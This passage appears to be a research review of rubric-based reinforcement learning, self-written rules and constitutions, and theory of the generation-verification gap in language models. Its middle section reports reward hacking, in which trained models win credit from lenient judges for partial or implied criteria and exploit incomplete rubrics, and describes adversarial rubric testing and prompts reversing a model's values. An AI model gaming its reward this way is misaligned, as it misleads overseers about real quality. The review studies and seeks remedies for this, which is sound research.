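The model's own rubrics helped about as much as Gemini's on the exams, but far less than a stronger model's on the research tasks. The exam results are fairly strong evidence because the answers are either right or wrong. However, Mei and colleagues used at most 400 questions from each benchmark, so chance could explain why scores rose and fell between rounds. To check whether the later rounds benefited only from longer training, they trained a fresh copy of the model on just the third round's rubrics. It did about as well as the model that had been through all three rounds.

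No stronger model wrote these rubrics, but the target first imitated 1,000 examples from Qwen3-32B, and search results added new information in every round. The rubrics also changed in style, with the share containing a numerical threshold rising from 4% in the first round to 42% in the second, compared with 96% for GPT-5's rubrics.

#### Training the rubric writer as well

As the target model improves, a fixed rubric distinguishes less and less between its responses. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the rubric writer alongside the target model. Both are versions of one model, each with its own small set of added parameters. For every prompt, one version writes several answers and the other writes several rubrics, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores every answer against every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics.

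The reward for a rubric has four equal parts. The first is the standard deviation of the scores it gives, which is high when the rubric separates the answers well. The second is the variety of its criteria, and the third is its similarity to a ready-made rubric. The fourth is how much the target model's answers improve, as scored with the ready-made rubric, after the model revises them using the new one.

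A variant that Ding and colleagues call fully self-supervised removes the ready-made rubrics and the similarity reward, and measures the improvement on the new rubric itself. They tested it only on Qwen3-4B, which they trained on medical questions from HealthBench, where physicians wrote the ready-made rubrics.

| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
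| Before training | 22.5% | 56.0% | 7.82 | 47.8% |
| Physicians' rubrics only | 27.8% | 42.2% | 6.04 | 32.5% |
| Joint training with physicians' rubrics | 36.6% | 60.5% | 7.74 | 53.9% |
| Joint training without them | 34.0% | 41.7% | 6.55 | 34.5% |

Without the physicians' rubrics, joint training kept most of its gain on HealthBench but made the model worse than the original on the other three benchmarks. Training on the physicians' rubrics alone caused similar declines. The best results came from combining a rubric writer that adapts with the physicians' fixed rubrics to guide it.

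The label "fully self-supervised" also overstates the variant's independence, because the target had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged every answer in training. DeepSeek-V3.2 also judged the tests, so some of the gain on HealthBench may come from learning what that judge accepts.

### Higher scores without better responses

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. In the tenant's example, suppose the calm revision adds "You have missed the legal deadline" without giving the deadline or a date. A strict judge would still mark the second criterion as unmet and leave the letter at 0.58, but a lenient judge would accept the added sentence and raise the score to 1.

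Mahmoud and colleagues made the first systematic study of this problem in rubric-based training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with model-generated rubrics, using a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same responses against the same rubrics. The researchers then calculated the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

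With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. By the end, most of the new credit the model received was wrong by the panel's standard. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

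Both judges made much the same kinds of mistakes. In about a third of these mistakes, the judge gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, as in the tenant's letter. In another third, it credited something the response had only implied. The rest were loose matches, such as accepting a mention of the general topic in place of a specific claim.

#### When the rubric is at fault

A better judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model with the one trained under the strong judge on medical questions. The panel's judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

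The likely reason is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 9% rewarded being correct or avoiding a fault. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer can go wrong, so the target model learned to include more. This explanation rests on a correlation, since the researchers didn't train on rubrics with a different balance. They also had time for only one run per condition, and the panel consisted of models, although it agreed with human experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other.

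HealthBench and ResearchQA, one of Mei and colleagues' research benchmarks, also score responses with rubrics, so longer answers that cover more points could do well on them without being better overall. The gains on multiple-choice exams and on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, are harder to explain this way.

#### Distortion over several rounds

When the target model writes the rubrics, faults can build up over successive rounds. Mei and colleagues continued the bootstrap procedure on Qwen3-30B-A3B past its usual stopping point. The model's average score on the research benchmarks fell from 51.3 after the second round to 22.7 after the fourth, and training broke down in the fifth. The researchers explain that each round trains the next rubric writer starting from a model that has already learned to exploit the previous rubrics. The SAMI and STaPLe experiments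 ended too early to rule out a similar collapse.

There was a warning in the scores. Mei and colleagues define polarization, P_n, as the share of scores in round n that are either 0 or at least 0.99. They recommend stopping when

P_n > max(0.15, 2P_{n−1})

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, polarization was 0.096 in the first round, 0.054 in the second and 0.195 in the third, so the stopping rule would have ended training one round before the collapse. The same pattern appeared at 14 billion parameters. Unlike the win rate that Ramji and colleagues suggest, polarization doesn't require an outside judge to compare each model with the previous one. It still needs testing on models other than these two.

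### Remedies

A stronger judge helps most, but it costs more. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger judge roughly halved the fall in overall quality on medical questions and reduced it by about four-fifths on scientific ones.

Another option is to stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal called the self-internalization gap. The target model writes responses o with the rubric C in its prompt x, and the researchers measure how much less probable those responses become when they remove the rubric:

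Δ = average of [ log π(o | x) − log π(o | x, C) ]

where the average is per token. As the model learns to behave as the rubric asks without seeing it, Δ rises towards zero. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's own score. Under the weak judge, the training score kept rising almost to the end and gave no such warning.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time. They score all responses to a prompt on the same criteria to keep the scores comparable. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tracked quality with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Late in training, dropping about half of the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from Claude by 2.0 points on medical questions and 7.0 on scientific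 ones.

Removing criteria at random works less well when some of them overlap. If three criteria cover nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight. Removing similar criteria together gave better results at every model size.

Dropout slowed the decline without preventing it. On scientific questions, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks were nearly as high without dropout, so stopping training at the peak would have given most of the benefit. Claude also scored the responses with rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether dropout helps when the rubric omits something important.

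*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to find such omissions before training starts. One agent writes a bad response that meets every criterion, and another confirms that the fault is serious. A third agent revises the rubric, and the revision counts only if it lowers the bad response's score and a reviewer approves the change. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France checks only for Paris, so the first agent gets full marks for an answer that places Paris in Asia. After up to seven rounds, scoring with the rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. Assistants trained with the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 tests.

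Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite played all of these roles, except that a separate judge applied the rubrics. A model can apparently find faults in its own rules when its task is to exploit them. This partly addresses the problem in SALMON, where people had to notice that the assistant had begun to praise itself. But the agents can repair only the faults that the model recognises.

Testing a remedy is easier when researchers know the judge's flaws. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately build biases into a judge so they can see when a target model starts to exploit each one. They have begun testing an agent that looks for that moment in the training logs.

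### Evidence on model size

The target models in these experiments range from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Five of the studies repeat an experiment at several sizes with essentially the same method.

| | Sizes of target, in billions of parameters | Measure | Result at each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 4, 8 | Gain from own rubrics after imitation, on IFEval and IFBench | 4.1, 5.2 points |
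| Ding and colleagues | 4, 8 | Lead of joint training over physicians' rubrics alone, on HealthBench Hard | 8.9, 3.9 points |
| Mei and colleagues | 8, 14, 30 | Gain on research benchmarks after two rounds, including imitation | 1.5, 3.3, 3.9 points |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7, 14, 32 | Rise in wrongly credited share under the weak judge, medical | About 25 points at each size |
| Yang, Guo and colleagues | 1.7, 4, 8 | Criteria wrongly credited late in training, medical | 58%, 47%, 40% |

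Mei and colleagues' results are the most encouraging for larger models, and Qwen3-30B-A3B is the largest assistant in these studies to have trained on rubrics it wrote itself. But the gains include the effect of the first training stage, in which the models imitated Qwen3-32B. At 8 billion parameters, imitation alone accounts for about two-thirds of the gain, and the researchers don't report its effect at the other sizes. Qwen3-30B-A3B also uses only about 3 billion parameters for each word, fewer than the 8-billion-parameter model, so the two differ less in scale than their total sizes suggest.

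Larger targets were no more prone to reward hacking in these tests, but the two studies that measured it kept the judge and the source of the rubrics the same while the target grew. A model that writes its own rubrics and judges its own answers would get better at both jobs as it grew, but also better at finding weaknesses in the rubrics and judgments. None of these studies shows which effect would be greater.

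## Do stronger models write better rules?

If more capable models write better rules, self-written rules should improve as the target model grows, which would be a good reason to expect the method to work at 70 billion parameters. The cleanest test keeps the model that applies the rules (the reader) fixed and changes only the writer. Few studies do this, and most of them put the rules in the reader's prompt instead of training the reader on them. Their results suggest that a writer needs some minimum ability, but beyond that, testing and revising the rules often matters more than the choice of writer.

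Some developers have assumed that a stronger writer is better. In *ITERALIGN*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write rules for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each model answered prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour, GPT-3.5-turbo flagged the bad responses, and GPT-4 wrote rules against their faults. The model then revised its responses and trained on the revisions. Vicuna 7B and 13B both started at 79% on a harmlessness test. With one set of prompts, the smaller model rose to 93% and the larger one only to 81%, though the test had fewer than 60 questions. Chen and colleagues never tried another writer, so their results don't show whether the method needed GPT-4.

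### One reader, several writers

*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models as writers of agent skills rather than constitutions. A skill is a short written guide to a type of task, such as editing spreadsheets, which a model reads before it starts. Six models first attempted a set of tasks, and five of them then wrote skills from the records of each model's attempts. Each of the six then tried new tasks with each skill written from its own attempts in its prompt. Repeating this in five domains gave 150 combinations of writer, reader and domain. The table gives averages over the domains, calculated from the paper's results.

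| Writer | Writer's own score without a skill | Gain for all six readers | Gain when the writer reads its own skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 1.8 points | 1.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | 2.1 points | 4.0 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 3.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 46.4% | 1.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 37.7% | 3.1 points | 2.8 points |

There is no sign that models that do better at a task write better guidance for it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst of the five at the tasks, but its skills were as useful as any other model's. It and GPT-5.4-mini both wrote better skills than the larger models in their families, though the differences are small enough that the exact ranking means little. Models do seem to need some minimum ability to write skills. Qwen3.5-9B couldn't reliably follow the procedure for writing them, so it served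 only as a reader.

The five models that both wrote and read skills gained 2.4 points on average from their own skills and 2.6 from the other models' skills. This is encouraging for self-written rules, because the models did almost as well with their own skills. But in a quarter of all combinations, the skills made the reader worse.

Harmful skills were hard to spot by reading them. When GPT-5.4 predicted which of two skills would work better, it was right 46% of the time, but only 16% of the time when their effects differed by at least five points. In one such pair, the better skill named specific failures and their remedies, while the worse one gave sensible general advice.

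Huang and colleagues used the measured results to find three criteria that distinguished useful skills, such as naming the mechanism behind a failure. Adding these criteria to the writers' prompts improved the skills in all nine combinations they tried, by 1.55 points on average. Adding criteria that a model had proposed without seeing any results, such as clarity and completeness, made the skills 0.59 points worse.

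### Robot constitutions by people and by a model

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, compared 339 constitutions for robots. People wrote some, Gemini models wrote others, and people wrote a third group that Gemini then amended. Gemini 1.5 Pro read all of them, so the comparison varies the kind of writer but not the strength of the model.

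To produce rules, the researchers started with photographs of homes and offices and had an image model add hazards. Gemini then wrote rules to prevent the resulting accidents. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. A merging step added a rule to the constitution only if the existing rules didn't cover it and it raised no ethical conflict. In the amending step, Gemini generated a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result and rewrote the rule to handle it, repeating this up to ten times.

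In the test, Gemini read a constitution, a situation and an instruction, and decided whether the instruction violated the constitution. The score is how often its answer matched people's judgment of whether the instruction was undesirable, and guessing would score about 50%. In the adversarial setting, the prompt also told Gemini that its sense of good and bad was reversed, but that it must still follow the constitution strictly. A high adversarial score suggests that Gemini's answers came from the rules rather than its own values.

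| Constitution | Writer | Length in characters | Normal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | A person | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| The Three Laws, amended ten times | A person, then Gemini | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Nine rules from Anthropic | People | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% |
| Anthropic's rules, amended ten times | People, then Gemini | 8,021 | 87.9% | 74.0% |
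| 128 rules based on science fiction | Gemini | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% |
| 128 rules based on images | Gemini | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% |
| The image rules, amended ten times | Gemini | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In the normal setting, it made little difference who wrote the constitution, and even having no constitution lowered the score by only a few points. That comparison is slightly unfair, because without a constitution Gemini had to answer a vaguer question about whether the instruction was desirable. Scores varied much more between constitutions in the adversarial setting. Among the results that Sermanet and colleagues list in full, serious human-written constitutions scored between 58% and 70%, and Gemini's scored between 58% and 80% before any amendment.

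Some of Gemini's advantage probably comes from length. A rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" is hard to misread, even for a reader with a warped sense of good and bad, and a long constitution can include many such rules. The longest of these human-written constitutions, a version of the Hippocratic Oath, has only 1,860 characters. The experiment included no long, detailed constitution written by people, so it can't show how much of the advantage comes from the writer and how much from length.

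A constitution's score doesn't depend only on its length, though. A 32-rule constitution based on science fiction and amended twice scored 78.9% in the adversarial setting, while the 128 image rules, with almost the same number of characters, scored 63.4%. On a separate set of questions about injuries, a six-rule constitution scored highest, at 94.7%, compared with 89.7% for no constitution.

Amending usually helped, but it lowered both of the Three Laws' scores after one, two, five and ten rounds. Gemini worked only from imagined cases, and no step in the procedure checked whether a change improved agreement with people. Keeping an amendment only when it raised the score on a separate set of labelled questions would probably have prevented these drops.

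### Search against a single attempt

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, used test results to choose between constitutions. Six agents, all running GPT-OSS-120B, play a game on a small grid. Two teams of three collect materials for a building project each, and every ten turns the game eliminates the agent that has contributed least. The researchers score a constitution by

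S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

where P is the average completion of the two projects, V is the share of agents still alive after 40 turns, and C measures how often agents attack or steal. The game always eliminates four of the six agents, so V can't exceed one third and S can't exceed 0.6.

| Constitution | Score | Projects completed | Actions spent on messages or gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-designed: be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
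| Claude Opus 4.5, in a single attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolutionary search | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The search started from a deliberately hostile constitution that scored 0. In each iteration, GPT-OSS-120B received a constitution with its score, productivity and conflict rate, and wrote a new version. The agents tried this version in two games, and the search kept good versions for further revision. It developed three groups of constitutions separately and swapped their best members between groups every five iterations. After 23 iterations, the search found a constitution whose first rule is to deposit useful materials immediately. Under this constitution, agents also broadcast a message only when they find a rich supply.

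Claude's first rule also put gathering and depositing above everything else, but its second rule told agents to coordinate by messages, and every message used up a turn. Claude had no game to watch, and this problem is hard to foresee from a description, though it is easy to see after watching one game.

Kumar and colleagues say that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they publish describes the game without the scoring formula and includes a statement that there is no explicit winner. The search prompt did include the score, along with a question about whether agents were wasting turns. The result therefore shows how valuable feedback was, but not that GPT-OSS-120B writes rules as well as Claude. A fairer comparison would let Claude revise its constitution after seeing the same games.

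Feedback didn't guarantee success either. The researchers ran three searches with only one group of constitutions, which reached 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255. The worst got stuck on constitutions that had agents talk too much, and finished below Claude's single attempt. The winning constitution is closely fitted to this game and its scoring. For example, its rule against attacking others ends with the reason that avoiding conflict "protects score". *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) extends the search to two competing factions, again without training the agents.

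### Revising rules after errors

In the game, the writer saw only summary scores. *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows the writer the individual mistakes. The task is to mark private information in documents, and the system has to learn what counts as "private" from labelled examples. One copy of a model applies the current rules to eight documents. A second copy examines what the first missed or wrongly marked, and decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule. Further copies write the new or edited rule. The system keeps the change only if it raises the score on the same eight documents. Otherwise, it tries again a few times before giving up.

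The score is F1, which is high only when the model finds most of the private passages and marks few others. The researchers ran the method with three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| F1 score | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal documents | 36.0 | 55.1 | 67.3 |
| Financial documents | 30.1 | 37.5 | 45.5 |
| Medical documents | 9.7 | 20.1 | 26.7 |

Larger models did better, but the same model wrote and applied the rules, so much of the increase could come from reading the rules better. There is some evidence that the writing improved too. The 3-billion-parameter model wrote short, repetitive rules, chose the wrong edits and kept adding rules when it should have changed old ones, while the 14-billion-parameter model had these problems much less. The medical figures are unreliable because each test used only 16 documents. In another set of results, without extra examples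 in the prompt, the medical scores were about 16, 10 and 16 at the three sizes.

Thareja and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest model on records of the largest one doing each job, taken from financial and medical documents. Its score on legal documents rose from 36.0 to 59.0. However, they fine-tuned the reader as well as the writers, and the reader improved so much that this could account for most of the gain. A judge model preferred the fine-tuned rule writer's output 97% of the time, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds, because GPT-5.4 did so badly at predicting which skills would work.

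### Separating the writer from the feedback

*C-MOP* (2026) comes closest to measuring the two effects separately. Its method repeatedly revises a prompt in response to a model's errors. The reader was always Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the writer was either the same model or a version of it trained to reason at length. The tests were Liar, a set of political claims to fact-check, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

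| Who revised the prompt | Liar | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40.9% | 81.7% |
| The reader itself | 58.2% | 83.5% |
| The reasoning version | 64.5% | 86.2% |

On Liar, a model revising its own prompt achieved about three-quarters of the gain achieved when a stronger model revised it. On BBH, where the gain with the stronger model was much smaller, the model's own revisions achieved only about two-fifths of it. A stronger model can therefore make better use of the same feedback, but how much this matters depends on the task.

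Skills written without feedback can be worse than no skills. In *SkillsBench* (2026), agents wrote skills for tasks they had not attempted. Fresh agents using these skills scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than agents with no skills, while curated skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. The writers in the study by Huang and colleagues had records of real attempts, and their skills helped in three-quarters of cases. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the results from the game.

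A capable model applying the rules can also hide differences between the models that wrote them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* tests candidate rules on labelled comparisons, drops the poor ones and rewrites the doubtful ones. This raised accuracy only from 64.5% to 65.5% when a language model applied the resulting constitutions, but from 60.7% to 64.6% when a simple majority vote of the rules decided instead. A language model can fill in what a vague rule leaves out, which may be why rules written by a weak model worked as well as those written by a strong one in the SAMI experiments.

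Models also fill those gaps differently. Two models that both considered a rule relevant agreed on which response it favoured about 72% of the time, while a single model agreed with itself about 81% of the time. A rule tested with one model may therefore work less well with another. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that a prompt developed for a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.5% to 17.6%, but that reusing prompts this way helped only some pairs of models. Self-written rules have an advantage here because the writer and the reader start out as the same model.

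A capable model of 70 billion parameters will therefore probably have less trouble writing rules than finding out which of them work. The successful methods here relied on labels, game scores or records of completed tasks, but rules about tact or honesty have no comparable measure of success. A stronger model could supply the missing judgments, as it did for many of the rubrics used in reinforcement learning, but the smaller model would then be writing its own rules without setting the standard for selecting them.

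## Theory and measurements of the limits of self-improvement

A model that wrote its own rules and decided which ones worked would need no labels, reference answers or stronger model. It isn't obvious that such a model could improve, because according to the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, processing data can't add information. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out a similar puzzle in ordinary RLHF, where passing human comparisons through a reward model can only lose information but still gives the strongest results.

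The usual explanation for self-improvement is that models don't use everything they have learned when they respond. Similarly, a person who can't recall how to spell "accommodate" may still notice that "accomodate" looks wrong. If a model recognises good responses more reliably than it produces them, it can filter its own output and train on what is left. How much it can improve depends on the size of that difference, which researchers have measured mostly in mathematics.

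### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the improvement in a model's output when the model filters or reweights its own answers:

gap(f) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

Here J(f) is the average quality of model f's answers, and f[w] is the same model with those answers reweighted according to its own verification. The simplest reweighting is a filter, which keeps some answers and discards the rest.

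Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its filter passes 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, which leaves 48 right and 16 wrong, so 75% of the remaining answers are right. A second model gets 90 right, and its filter passes 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. That leaves 81 right and 4 wrong, or about 95% right. In general, if the filter passes a share a of right answers and b of wrong ones, an accuracy of p becomes

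pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

| Accuracy before | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Accuracy after | Gain | Fall in the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 40% | 75.0% | 15.0 points | 37.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 40% | 95.3% | 5.3 points | 52.9% |
| 90% | 80% | 40% | 94.7% | 4.7 points | 47.4% |

The second model gains far fewer points than the first but removes a larger share of its own errors. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which is the gain on each prompt divided by the room for improvement, averaged over prompts.

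In the last row of the table, the more accurate model uses the weaker model's filter, and the share of errors removed still rises from 37.5% to 47.4%. The relative gap therefore tends to grow as a model gets more accurate, even if its verification stays the same. In this example, that effect accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between the two models.

### Measurements in mathematics

Song and colleagues measured the gap on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, with 21 base models from six families. Each model wrote 128 answers to each problem and verified every one. In one method, the model immediately judged an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability of "Correct" was the score. In another, it wrote a short justification and then a score from 1 to 10 or a verdict. In a third, it compared answers in a knockout tournament. The table compares models of about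 7 and 70 billion parameters when answers are scored from 1 to 10 and only those scoring at least 8 are kept.

| Family, smaller and larger model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 70B | 11.6%, 48.4% | 0.3, 3.4 points | 0.4%, 12.2% |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 45.7%, 74.2% | 2.1, 2.6 points | 6.2%, 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 49.3%, 71.7% | 2.1, 2.7 points | 7.0%, 12.7% |
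| Qwen1.5, 7B and 72B | 53.2%, 74.6% | 1.8, 2.5 points | 5.5%, 15.0% |
| Qwen2, 7B and 72B | 76.4%, 81.7% | 2.0, 2.1 points | 13.7%, 14.3% |

The larger model has the larger relative gap in every model family. But Qwen2 7B, which is more accurate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, has about the same relative gap. Song and colleagues therefore relate the gap to training compute, which depends on the amount of training data as well as model size. They suggest that the relative gap rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, but they found no such trend in the absolute gap.

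The relative gap clearly trends upward with compute across the whole range. They call the rise monotonic, meaning that more compute never lowers the gap, but the figures don't quite support this. With the scoring used in the table, Qwen1.5's relative gap falls from 6.9% at 4 billion parameters to 5.5% at 7 billion.

Greater accuracy alone would produce some of that trend. To separate generation from verification, Song and colleagues had models verify each other's answers. When the generator stayed the same, larger verifiers produced larger gaps, so verification does improve with scale. The gap shrank when the verifier stayed the same and the generator grew, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and they are harder to detect. In self-improvement, the generator and verifier grow together, and on these problems the better verification seems to have more than offset the subtler errors.

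#### Exceptions to the trend

Song and colleagues conclude that the smallest models can't improve themselves, naming Qwen1.5 0.5B, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 2 7B. Their results clearly support this only for Qwen1.5 0.5B, which gained nothing or got worse with nearly every kind of verification. The other two gained very little when they wrote justifications, but gained a few points when they rated answers immediately and kept only the top-rated ones. Self-improvement probably requires some minimum ability. The findings on human-written rules at 22 and 175 billion parameters also suggest thresholds, though for different abilities.

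The kind of verification matters for larger models too. When Qwen1.5 14B judged its answers immediately and kept the top fifth, accuracy fell by 5.6 points, but when it wrote out its verdicts, accuracy rose by 1.8. Different kinds of verification also catch different errors. When Song and colleagues required answers to pass all three checks, Qwen2 72B's gap rose to 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check.

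The trend disappeared in two of the three families of instruction-tuned models that Song and colleagues tested. This is a problem for predictions about self-written rules, because STaPLe starts from instruction-tuned models. The researchers note that some recent models already went through self-improvement during fine-tuning, so they may have less left to gain.

The task matters even more. On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve, nearly all models below 70 billion parameters gained almost nothing from filtering or got worse. Results varied even among models with about 70 billion parameters. Qwen2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles before filtering and gained 17 points. Llama 3.1 70B gained 5.5 points and Qwen1.5 72B about one, while Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B did slightly worse. Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining data contains plenty of checked mathematics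 but few checked sudokus. If so, a model has to learn to check solutions for each kind of task.

Newer results are also mixed. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) trains Qwen3 models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters on answers they verified themselves. Average scores in mathematics, science and coding improved at every size, but the gains didn't rise steadily with size, possibly because the larger models could already solve many of the training questions. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) finds that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model verifies its own answers better than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, but finds no simple relation between size and self-verification across model families.

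#### Repeated rounds

Song and colleagues then trained Qwen1.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on their own filtered answers for several rounds. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size, though it took four on a harder set of mathematics problems. The larger models didn't keep improving for noticeably longer. Two of the three STaPLe models also stalled after three rounds, even though they had reference answers.

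The training also made the answers less varied. After several rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model was more likely to solve a problem when given a few attempts, but less likely when given many. It had apparently settled on wrong answers to some problems, and its own verification kept accepting them. The loss of variety didn't occur when the researchers filtered with the true answers, but it did when they used the 72-billion-parameter model as the verifier. A stronger verifier may therefore not be enough to sustain self-improvement if it still makes mistakes.

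Training a model to verify its answers as well as produce them might help. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) finds that training a model only to verify its own mathematics answers improves those answers about as much as training it to produce them. This doesn't show that a model could keep improving at both without outside information.

### The gap on factual questions

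Checking a fact usually requires the same knowledge as stating it, as with the legal deadline in the tenant's letter. On trivia from the Natural Questions data set, Song and colleagues found almost no gap at any model size. Qwen2 72B answered 41% of the questions correctly, and filtering changed this by less than a third of a percentage point.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuned models on sentences that stated them. They used four model families, with one model of 3 to 4 billion parameters and one of 11 to 14 billion from each. All the models learned to recognise a correct statement of a fact before they could produce the fact when asked. The gap between recognising and producing facts usually closed with more training, and closed faster in the larger models. When training moved on to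 unrelated facts, the models soon could no longer produce the old ones but still recognised many of them.

Frontier models showed the same pattern with real facts. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. It accepted 80% of the correct scores it was given to check and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If it could filter its own answers that well, its accuracy would rise from 50% to 87%. The real gain would probably be much smaller, because the researchers supplied the incorrect scores, and a model is probably worse at rejecting mistakes it was already likely to make. Filtering also can't help if the right score never appears among the model's attempts. These limits could explain why Song and colleagues found no gap on trivia, although they also used older models and a simpler check.

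Smaller models distilled from the frontier models (trained to imitate them) had wider gaps on facts than the full-sized versions, and the gap was narrowest on facts that a model had seen often in training. These results therefore don't suggest that the gap on facts grows with model size. A larger model that has learned more facts may have less to gain from checking its own answers.

When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, the models switched to stating the new one but accepted both as correct when asked to verify them. Nobody has tested here whether values behave the same way. If they do, a model trained on revised rules could follow them in its responses while still approving responses that only the old rules allowed, which would make it a poor judge for the next round of training.

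### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of where the gap comes from. A language model writes one word at a time, so it may seldom produce the whole response that it rates most highly. Suppose it starts with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40%. After "Yes", three continuations are equally likely, so each of those responses has a probability of 20%. After "No", there is only one continuation, so that response has a probability of 40%. Choosing the most likely next word at each step leads to a "Yes" response, but the most likely whole response begins with "No".

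Finding the likeliest response can take an impractical amount of computation, while calculating the probability of a given response is easy. In sharpening, the model generates many responses, picks the ones it rates most highly, and trains on them until it produces such responses directly. The theory mostly uses the simplest possible rating, the log-probability of the whole response:

r(y | x) = log π(y | x)

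Sharpening makes a model's knowledge easier to use without adding to it. It helps only if the responses the model rates highly are good, and the theory assumes this instead of proving it.

The number of samples a model needs to improve itself depends on how often it already produces its top-rated response y\*. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average of 1/π(y\* | x) over prompts. If the top-rated response has a 5% chance on every prompt, the coefficient is 20. They prove that, for any method that can only sample responses and read their probabilities, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows roughly in proportion to this coefficient. Fine-tuning on the best of many samples comes close to that minimum. Reinforcement learning can avoid the dependence on coverage by exploring less likely responses, but only with further assumptions, including a clear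 margin between the top-rated response and the others.

The researchers sampled 50 responses per question and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. This did better than a single random sample for every combination of model and task. It often did better than choosing the most likely word at each step, but sometimes did worse. Some models were too weak for their probabilities to be informative, and sometimes the most likely responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning. Training Phi-3.5-Mini on its own most likely answers raised its accuracy on hard mathematics problems by 19% relative to the original model, but by only 2% on easier ones.

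The theorems don't include model size. Larger models probably produce their best responses more often and rate them more accurately, which would make sharpening more efficient and more useful. But sharpening has nothing left to do once a model nearly always gives the response it rates highest, whether or not that response is right. This fits the pattern Song and colleagues saw, in which models improved for a few rounds and then gave less varied responses, with some mistakes becoming entrenched.

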